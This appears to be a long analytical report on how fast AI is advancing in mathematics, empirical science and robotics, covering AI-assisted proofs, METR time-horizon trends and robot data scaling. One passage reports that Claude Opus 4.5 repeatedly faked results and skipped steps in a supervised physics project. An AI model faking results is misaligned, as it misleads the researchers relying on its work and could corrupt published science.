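*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, a task without automatic scoring. Its researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below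 the bar" a year earlier. The two findings are compatible if the bar is somewhat lower than being useful to METR.

### Solving a stated problem

AI has gone furthest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the work from an easier version of the problem to a setting where two ideas looked likely to combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof was therefore a collaboration between Claude and an expert who had wanted to solve the problem since his student days.

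Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every deduction. Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one people meant, and Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts would still need to do so. Separately written tools matched the theorem against the statement in Mathlib, Lean's community library, which mathematicians had already vetted. An independent rebuild reproduced the proof byte for byte, and several checking programs accepted it. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the next day.

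Two other famous results came from theoretical computer science:

- **The Unique Games Conjecture** implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, which in practice usually means hopeless for large cases. OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction.
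- **VP ≠ VNP** concerns two formulas for combining the numbers in a square grid. The permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. There are quick ways to compute the determinant, but VP ≠ VNP means there is none for the permanent using only addition and multiplication. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

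Both results also have Lean versions. In October 2025, Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* reported that many researchers couldn't see how systems trained on existing human ideas would contribute fresh insights. Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof answers that doubt for at least one field.

Proof-checking software such as Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can be hard to say how much of the proof people contributed. In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" and give a fluid infinite speed. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, noted that Tristan Buckmaster had announced progress he had made with Alpöge only hours earlier, based on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the proof after learning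 which method he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this, Scientific American reported.

People had posed all four questions long before. The closest to an exception came in August, when Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but found a different result about the zeta function, the function the hypothesis is about. Anthropic describes this result as an unintended by-product of the original request. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Noticing a publishable result while working on something else is part of a scientist's job, but two of Anthropic's mathematicians had to work out how this one related to earlier research.

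AI is weak at explaining its proofs. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, but it ran past 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The scientist rule requires a system to write papers that specialists prefer at least half the time, and they would surely not prefer this one. However, human experts have unpacked an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October.

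### Carrying out a whole study

Empirical science has no equivalent of Lean. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* collects results from tests of scientific ability, some of which include human scores.

| Test | What it involves | Best AI score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | More than 2,700 chemistry questions | Above the human average | Below the best AI |
| PHYBench | Original physics problems | 36.9% | 61.9% |
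| PaperArena | Research tasks for AI agents | 38.8% | 83.5% |
| UnivEarth | Questions about Earth observation data | 33% | No comparison |
| BixBench | Real-world analysis of biological data | About 17% | No comparison |
| ReplicationBench | Replicating entire astrophysics papers | Under 20% | No comparison |

The best models answered chemistry questions well but did badly when they had to analyse real data or repeat a whole study. Where the table gives no human comparison, we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the difficulty of the task. For example, a working biologist might not score 100% on BixBench.

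These results are also old, mostly describing models from 2025, and newer scores on the same tests are hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so AI has since come close to the maximum score on at least one demanding test. The 17% on BixBench is best read as a minimum for today's systems, and how far they exceed it is one of the larger gaps in the evidence.

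AI agents are much better at individual research tasks than at whole projects. In a 2025 study of 57 agents by Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and colleagues, the agents completed specific research tasks about 70% of the time. When they had to come up with an idea, plan and run an experiment, and analyse the data for a full report, they succeeded only 1% of the time, Scientific American reported. If a project were a chain of independent steps with a 70% success rate, about 13 steps would bring the overall rate down to 1% (0.7^13). Robots have the same problem with long chores, and the same remedy should help, because an agent that notices a mistake can often rerun the analysis.

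In December 2025, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical physics project as he would a second-year graduate student. Claude repeatedly faked results and skipped steps. *The 'atomic bomb' of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026) reports that Schwartz spent more than 50 hours on oversight, exchanged over 51,000 messages with the model and reviewed 110 drafts. He also checked the work against his own calculations, which he did not show to the model. The paper took two weeks instead of three to five months, but Schwartz had to supply the question and catch the errors. A less expert user might have published the faked results.

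### Discoveries confirmed in the laboratory

Experiments had confirmed only a few AI discoveries by the time of Stanford HAI's review. The best-known system behind them is Google's AI co-scientist, whose output researchers validated in three biomedical areas. Scientists set the system's research goals, and people did the laboratory work.

Some systems do more of the physical work. Coscientist, which Gabe Gomes and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, plans complex chemical reactions and runs them on robotic laboratory equipment. Stanford HAI describes a similar system, ChemAgents, that makes and optimises chemicals on a robotic platform. Like Amazon's warehouse arm, both systems work in a space that engineers prepared for them.

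Other systems make discoveries in data that people have already collected. James Zou and colleagues at Stanford gave one a published paper and its RNA data. It found that certain immune cells in people with COVID-19 are more likely to swell up as they die, an idea the original researchers had not explored. The finding was new, but people had chosen the paper and run the experiment that produced the data. None of these systems both chose its own question and carried a new experiment through to a confirmed result.

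AI can propose far more hypotheses than laboratories can afford to test, and drug candidates still need years of clinical trials. This makes it more important to judge which hypotheses are worth testing. A biologist may be able to pay for only three experiments and has to choose them well, while a mathematician can let a system try a thousand approaches because bad ones use only computing time.

### Judging arguments

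Scientists also have to judge whether arguments, including their own, are sound. In another of METR's November tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. METR had used a dataset of this kind in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. That dataset, from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), contains 287 positions and 763 human-written critiques of them. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains the scoring. A model rates each critique on seven qualities, such as correctness and clarity, and loses more points the further its ratings are from a human reference rater's. Overall quality gets half the weight.

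Agreement with a reference rater is a weaker standard than Lean's proof checking. A model that disagrees with the rater may be wrong, or it may have found a flaw that the rater missed, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

AI is already useful for finding errors in mathematical arguments. Around the time of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a draft in which Alessandro Maria Masullo claimed to prove, without AI, a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis. Within hours, readers using several AI models reported problems with it.

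### Will the gap last?

So AI does best where it can check its answers quickly, and forecasters disagree about what will happen to the rest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Those who expect the gap to persist point to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Research directions can't be scored quickly, and a panel of experts would be slow, expensive and often divided.

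The pattern of progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. OpenAI reported that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this difference is large and growing.

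The opposing view is that progress on open-ended work follows progress on verifiable tasks after a lag. A model that gets better at proofs and programs may learn habits that help elsewhere, such as looking for counterexamples, and developers can turn some open-ended work into verifiable tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn did this in TasteVal, which scores the choice of experiments, a skill that seems to depend on taste. Models went from well below the experts to above the best of them. The rise in METR's rating for evaluation design is better evidence of a lag, because human judges still rated that work.

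TASTE is the main evidence against a lag, since newer models did no better than older ones. But it is too small to rule out steady progress. If a model's true accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, it would be expected to get only about nine more of the 92 pairs right, a gain that chance could easily mask. TASTE also covers only one field. IdeaTaste is far larger and found a similar weakness in four research areas, but it covers models at only one point in time, so it can't show whether the weakness is shrinking.

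The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose ability on verifiable tasks doubles every four months and ability on open-ended tasks doubles every year. The gap between them grows without limit, as Kapoor and colleagues' phrase suggests, yet open-ended ability still eventually reaches any fixed human level. Forecasting the scientist milestone requires knowing how far open-ended ability is below a working scientist's and how fast it is rising, and neither can be worked out from the gap between the two kinds of task.

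Present evidence suggests that AI is more likely to catch up late than to be permanently blocked in work that yields some feedback within days or weeks, such as designing evaluations or short experiments. The case for eventual catch-up is much weaker for choosing research directions, because the results take years and so provide little feedback for training or testing AI.

### Which milestones AI has reached

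The answer depends on which version of the milestone we use. The narrowest requires only that AI solve already-stated problems as well as a professional can. AI has clearly passed that point in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Yates (2026) goes further in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expecting people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". That is plausible for proving theorems, though a human guided this proof.

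| Field | Solving problems that people set | Doing the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reached | Not shown; choosing questions and explaining proofs are the main doubts |
| Computer science | Reached in theory, and in AI experiments with quick feedback | Not shown; models are still weak at choosing between proposals |
| Chemistry | Reached for written questions, not shown for research problems | Not shown; robots can run some reactions in prepared laboratories |
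| Cell biology | Not shown; some AI hypotheses have held up in experiments | Not shown; people still choose the questions and run most experiments |
| Ecology | No direct test; the nearest result is 33% on Earth observation questions in 2025 | Not shown |

The scientist rule requires all five fields, and none has met it yet. In mathematics, AI has contributed to prize-worthy discoveries, the standard set by the Nobel Turing Challenge, before anyone has shown that it can do an ordinary mathematician's whole job. This reverses the expected order, since such discoveries look harder than ordinary competence. The Riemann proof would probably still not qualify for the Challenge, which requires an AI scientist to work "fully or highly autonomously", because Alpöge was steering the AI.

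## What do trends in task length predict, and how far can they be trusted?

Forecasters need to know how fast AI is improving to turn today's results into a date. Percentage scores are a poor measure of this, because models reach the top of a benchmark within a year or two, and a ten-point gain on one benchmark has no obvious equivalent on the next. In 2025 METR proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours of skilled human work. This made it possible to put models from 2019 and 2025 on the same chart. That chart has since become one of the most cited pieces of evidence about how soon AI could do research, but there is no comparable chart for robotics.

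### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes about eight hours.

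1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt cannot dominate. Where nobody succeeded, the researchers estimate the time.
2. Each AI model attempts the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program scores the results.
3. For each model, the researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of human time.
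4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve has the formula

*p* = σ(*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope *β* measures how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%. On METR's tasks *β* averages about 0.6, so a model with a four-hour horizon should complete about 65% of two-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks.

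Time horizons measure task length by how long people take, though they are often misread as how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could split them up.

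The researchers plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

### From seven months to 3.6

| Estimate | Longest horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 212 days, or 7 months, since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 196 days since 2019; 131 since 2023; 89 since 2024 |
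| November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | About 3.6 months |

The estimate that task length doubles every seven months is out of date, although people still quote it. As early as 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed that models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, but much of that fall came from the new tasks rather than from new models, so it overstates any acceleration in AI itself. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

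By May 2026 the best models were completing so many of the tasks that METR warned against relying on measurements above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues therefore used new, harder tasks for the November estimates, still with checkable answers. As a rough check on their doubling time of 3.6 months, the increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The 3.6-month and 4.2-month figures are based on different tasks, so the small difference between them means little.

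Extrapolating the trend has worked at least once over a short period. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used it to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 60% interval from about 15 to 40. Seven weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the January forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. The November estimate of 27 hours is still close to the original median, although the tasks had changed again.

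### Extrapolating to a working year

If the doubling time *d* stays constant, going from a horizon *h* to a longer horizon *H* takes *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*). Going from 27 hours to a work-year of 2,000 hours takes log₂(2,000/27), or about 6.2, doublings.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
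| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

Counting from November 2026, models' task horizon would reach a work-year in autumn 2028 at the recent pace and in mid-2030 at the historical one. These dates depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon is 13.5 hours instead of 27, the 2028 date moves 3.6 months later, but if doublings take twice as long, it moves 22 months later.

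Statistical intervals can badly understate this kind of uncertainty. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for when models would reach a horizon of one work-month. At the recent pace, models will reach it in about September 2027, more than a year before the interval begins. The interval allowed for errors in measuring the past trend but not for a change in the trend, and Kwa and colleagues warned that real forecasts would have larger errors. The choice of which years to fit affected the forecast more than all the sampling error did. They calculated that if the 2024–2025 pace continued, the date would probably be much earlier, with a 50% chance that it would fall in 2027 or early 2028.

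More recent extrapolations have the same limitation. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend lines to 2,000-hour tasks and gives a range of dates by resampling the models 10,000 times. The range accounts for uncertainty from which models companies happened to release, but not from the choice of tasks or a future change of pace.

There is even an argument that the line cannot stay straight. An AI that could do everything an expert can, at any length, would have an infinite horizon, which growth with a constant doubling time never reaches. Growth would eventually have to become faster than exponential. The argument doesn't show when that would happen, and forecasts can depend heavily on what they assume about it. In notes on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that in one well-known forecasting model, from the AI Futures Project, varying how quickly doublings get easier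 can move the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Shortages of computing power could bend the line the other way by slowing growth.

### What a year-long horizon would leave open

A 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks would be a remarkable achievement, but it would not be equivalent to passing the year-long trial in the scientist rule, even though 2,000 hours is about a working year. METR's tasks leave out most of what makes research hard, because someone else has already chosen the question, written the instructions and decided what counts as success.

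Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation was novel or the feedback unclear. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper, which the scientist rule requires, would score between 9 and 15, higher than any task they scored.

A year-long task also differs in kind from a day-long one, because people almost never work alone for a year. They talk to colleagues, change their minds about the goal, and get advice from a manager. METR asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets ordinary feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. The question has no answer because none of the tasks involve a conversation with a human.

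A task's length also depends on who does it. METR bases its task lengths on the time taken by skilled people who are new to the particular problem. When contractors with this background fixed five real issues in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the same ratio held for long projects, a year of work for a newcomer, or 2,000 hours, would take an insider only about 110 to 400 hours. The ratio would probably shrink as the newcomer learned the project, but the insider's time is still the relevant comparison for research because working scientists are insiders.

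A time horizon measured on software tasks does not transfer to ecology, or even to mathematics. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis when the longest measured software horizons were around a day. One success with expert guidance is little evidence that Claude could complete such tasks half the time, but it shows that horizons in one field only loosely limit what AI can achieve in another.

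### Computer screens and roads

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. Most of them lacked proper human timings, so the estimates are rough, but some of the differences between domains are too large to be noise.

| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
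| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to software |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

Computer use was about two years behind and improving at a similar rate. A small weakness, clicking in the wrong place, may explain part of the lag. One benchmark's developers found that it was involved in 75% of failures. If clicking is the only obstacle, models could catch up quickly once someone fixes it.

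The whole method depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, and the video result shows what happens when length makes little difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from such a shallow slope gives it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which has no practical meaning. METR discards results when the slope, *β*, is below 0.25 for most models.

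Ordinary office work may not meet the same condition. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) estimates that AI's success rate on text-based tasks from many occupations falls only from 67% for the shortest tasks to 44% for the longest. Success on these tasks seems to be rising gradually at every length, so a time horizon would summarize the progress poorly. The success rate is projected to reach between 88% and 97% on most of the tasks by 2030, at a quality that is just good enough.

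The self-driving row is the most relevant to the toddler milestone because it is the only one in which the machine acts in the physical world. At its rate of one doubling every 20 months, the 6.2 doublings that take 22 months in software would take more than ten years. But driving is an imperfect guide to handling toys, because a car is supposed to avoid touching objects, and METR measured its progress by the time between failures rather than by the length of tasks. Progress in self-driving may be slow because progress on physical tasks is slow in general, or only because the last rare errors are hard to remove.

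### A missing series for robots' hands

No comparable series seems to exist for robot manipulation. METR listed RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, only as an idea for later work. According to the survey *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025), researchers usually report a robot's success rate and how long the *robot* takes. One benchmark, CALVIN, counts how many instructions in a row the robot completes before its first mistake. This measures task length, but nobody has converted it into the time a person would need.

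The nearest thing to a trend comes from Playground, a company that ranks robot-control models. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best model's odds of beating the older π0 model rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. On five benchmarks Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months.

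This large change is hard to convert into a date. A ninefold rise in the odds takes a model from winning 50% of comparisons to 90%, or from 90% to almost 99%, and neither step has an equivalent in human ability. The rise also coincided with the arrival of two general-purpose language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which now rank above every system built specifically for robots. The three months of growth may therefore be a one-time jump from adding a new kind of system, rather than a new rate. Playground calculates that if the pace holds, the top system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, so its extrapolation can be checked by then.

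Building a proper series for physical tasks would require accounting for the model's speed as well as timing people on household chores. METR ignores how long a model takes, which is reasonable for software because a program stays as it is while the model computes, but a robot has to catch a falling cup before it lands. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tests manipulation tasks that have to be finished within a limited time. Human operators scored 85.4%. An agent using GPT-6.1 Sol scored zero in real time, 23.3% when its computing time counted for only a tenth, and 46.1% when it counted for a hundredth. Much of its failure therefore came from slow computation, which a test that ignored computing time would have missed. The zero may also understate the agent's skill, because some tasks give no credit for partial progress.

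To measure such a trend for robots, researchers would need to test several generations of them on the same tasks, keep the objects and rooms comparable for years, and have outsiders score the results. They would also need to check that the time a task takes humans predicts how difficult it is for robots. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, doubt that human time is the best scale for robotics, and their doubt seems justified for toddler skills. Pinching a crumb between thumb and finger takes a second, so ranking tasks by human time would place it among the easiest, however hard it is for robots. A better scale might be the age at which half of children can do a task. A robot's score would then be an age in months, and the toddler milestone would be a point on the chart. We don't yet know whether tasks get harder for robots in the same order as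 for children, and Moravec's paradox is a reason to expect some differences.

Until someone builds such a series, choosing a doubling time is close to guesswork. METR put the coffee-making horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes. Going from there to half-hour chores would take 3.9 doublings, which is 14 months at the recent software pace and six and a half years at the self-driving pace.

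### How much do the error bars matter?

One weakness of the software series is its shortage of long tasks. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from just under three hours to just over twelve. For Opus 4.6, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, too wide to show with any confidence that Opus 4.6 was the better model.

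METR replies that the slope is much more certain than any single point. If a batch of tasks is unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the doubling time hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by redoing the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the forecast date for a work-year horizon by about four months at the recent pace.

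So wide error bars on individual models are a smaller problem than they look. An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would change the slope of the trend line. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short, the newest models' horizons would come out too low, and the real doubling time would be shorter than the estimate. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR. METR similarly worries that its guesses at the length of tasks nobody timed might exaggerate or hide the acceleration in 2025.

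### Tidy tests and real work

Critics more often object that METR's tasks are unrealistically tidy. This matters because people use the chart to make claims about much more than software tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart online often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

Models do worse on messy work. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about eight percentage points in METR's original data, and scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Researchers disagree about whether models are also improving more slowly on messy work. Kwa and colleagues found that they were not, since success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the tidier and the messier half. But even the messier half was fairly tidy, and models did poorly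 on METR's later judgement tasks, so progress on messy work may still be slower.

Naam has the strongest numbers on the other side, comparing METR-style estimates of task horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR-style figures from models' scores on another index.

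A ratio of 33 is about five doublings. If the ratio stays constant and task length doubles every 3.6 months, real work lags behind the tests by about 18 months, which complicates forecasts based on the trend but doesn't refute them. If the ratio is growing, as Naam argues, task length doubles more slowly in real work than in the tests, and extrapolating from the tests gives dates that are increasingly too early. Naam's evidence for growth covers only June to October 2026, which is too short a period to settle the question. A direct test of real work also weakens the case for fast progress. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

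### From 50% to 99%

A model that fails half the time is not much use for many jobs. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about five hours. With *β* = 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or roughly eight minutes.

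The eight-minute figure is only an illustration, because nobody has the data to measure a 99% horizon. METR estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Almost all of the tasks would also have to be free of errors, because if 2% of them were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon.

METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at the same rate as lower-reliability ones, since the doubling times at 50% and 80% reliability were almost identical, at 212 and 213 days. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures come from the same two-parameter curve and so are not fully independent. If METR is right, AI will reach a given task length at 99% reliability about 7.7 doublings after reaching it at 50%, a delay of 28 months at the recent pace and 54 months at the historical one.

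This delay matters less when failures do little harm. Even a 5% success rate may be enough for writing proofs if Lean can reject the bad ones, but a robot carrying a glass can't try again once it has broken the glass.

### A scale without equal units

The most basic objection concerns the scale on the vertical axis. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" require a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. No measure of AI ability has this property. A higher score usually shows that a model is better, but not how much better.

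The objection can still apply to time horizons, even though hours are real units, because equal multiples of human time need not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found a clear example in METR's own data. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart.

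Their results are also partly reassuring. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's underlying ability without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. When they rescaled the results to fit METR's chart, the points were nearly identical to METR's. Outside the flat stretch, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, and they do not dispute the exponential growth. They worry about tasks longer than about 30 hours. If difficulty barely rises with length there, horizons would rise quickly with little real improvement. If it rises steeply, horizons would stall while models kept getting better.

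A forecaster can avoid part of Lewis's objection by predicting the date when the horizon passes 2,000 hours, which has a clear meaning whether or not the units are equal. The extrapolation to that date is more vulnerable, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, and the only reason to prefer the logarithm of human time is that the points so far have fallen close to a straight line on it. The longest horizon among those points is 27 hours, more than six doublings short of a 2,000-hour working year.

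## Will robot skill grow with data as language models did?

Robotics has no equivalent of METR's chart, but several companies have measured how a robot's performance changes with the amount of training data. Language models improved fairly predictably as developers trained them on more text. If robots improve in the same way with more recorded movement, when they reach the toddler milestone will depend partly on how fast people can make the recordings. Language model developers could use text already on the internet, but almost nobody had recorded how hands move when they open a jar.

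### How developers train a robot model

A robot foundation model learns mostly by prediction. It takes in camera images, an instruction such as "put the shoes away" and usually the positions of the robot's joints, then outputs a short sequence of movements. During training, a program compares that sequence with what a person did at the same point in a recording and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The model's prediction error is this difference measured on recordings not used in training.

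*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a typical course of training:

1. The developers start with a model that already understands images and text.
2. In pretraining, it learns from more than 100,000 hours of people doing tasks with handheld grippers. Another AI model captions each clip with what changed in the scene.
3. In post-training, it learns from about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data how to control robot arms and follow ordinary instructions.
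4. For a hard new task, the developers can add a few hours of examples.

Teleoperation gives the most direct data because it records the robot's own cameras and joints, but each hour of it takes an hour of human work. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used about 20,000 hours from nine kinds of two-armed robot. According to *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, though, a teleoperation kit with four arms now costs a little over $30,000, roughly what a single arm used to cost.

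Recording people directly is faster. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, growing by 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026, Generalist had over 500,000 hours for its next model, GEN-1, all from devices people wore while working. Ordinary cameras can also record people's movements. For *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,854 hours of video, nearly all from head-mounted cameras, and used software to estimate the positions of 21 points on each hand.

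Simulation is the cheapest source of training data, but it has helped robots with sprinting far more than with handling objects. Robots already at work can also supply data by recording what they do, but someone first has to build a robot good enough to sell.

### What ten times more data buys

A scaling law is a formula for how error falls as data grows. Generalist uses a power law:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*_c / *D*)^α

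Here *L* is the prediction error, *D* is the amount of data, and *D*_c and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^−α. If α is 0.1, the error falls by about 21%. If α is 0.3, the error halves, and halving it again takes 100 times the original data.

Some error may remain however much data there is. *Mind to Hand* (2025) therefore uses a formula with a floor, *L* = *E* + *B*/*D*^β, where *B* and β play the same roles as before and *E* is the error that more data can't remove. Suppose the total error is 10, *E* is 4, and β is 0.3. Ten times as much data halves the other 6, so the total drops to 7, whereas it would drop to 5 if there were no floor.

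The largest recent experiments found that more data helped.

| Source | Data compared | Prediction error | Results on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperation | Not given | Success rises throughout, but the finished model averages 17% over 100 tasks |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | Falls from about 0.024 to 0.015 | Average score, with credit for partial progress, rises from 0.30 to 0.71 |
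| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 0 to 20,000 hours with handheld grippers | Falls | Success is 26% with no such data, 53% at 2,500 hours and 75% at 20,000 |
| Generalist | Up to 270,000 hours from wearable devices | Follows a power law; exponent unpublished | Success rises in blind comparisons |

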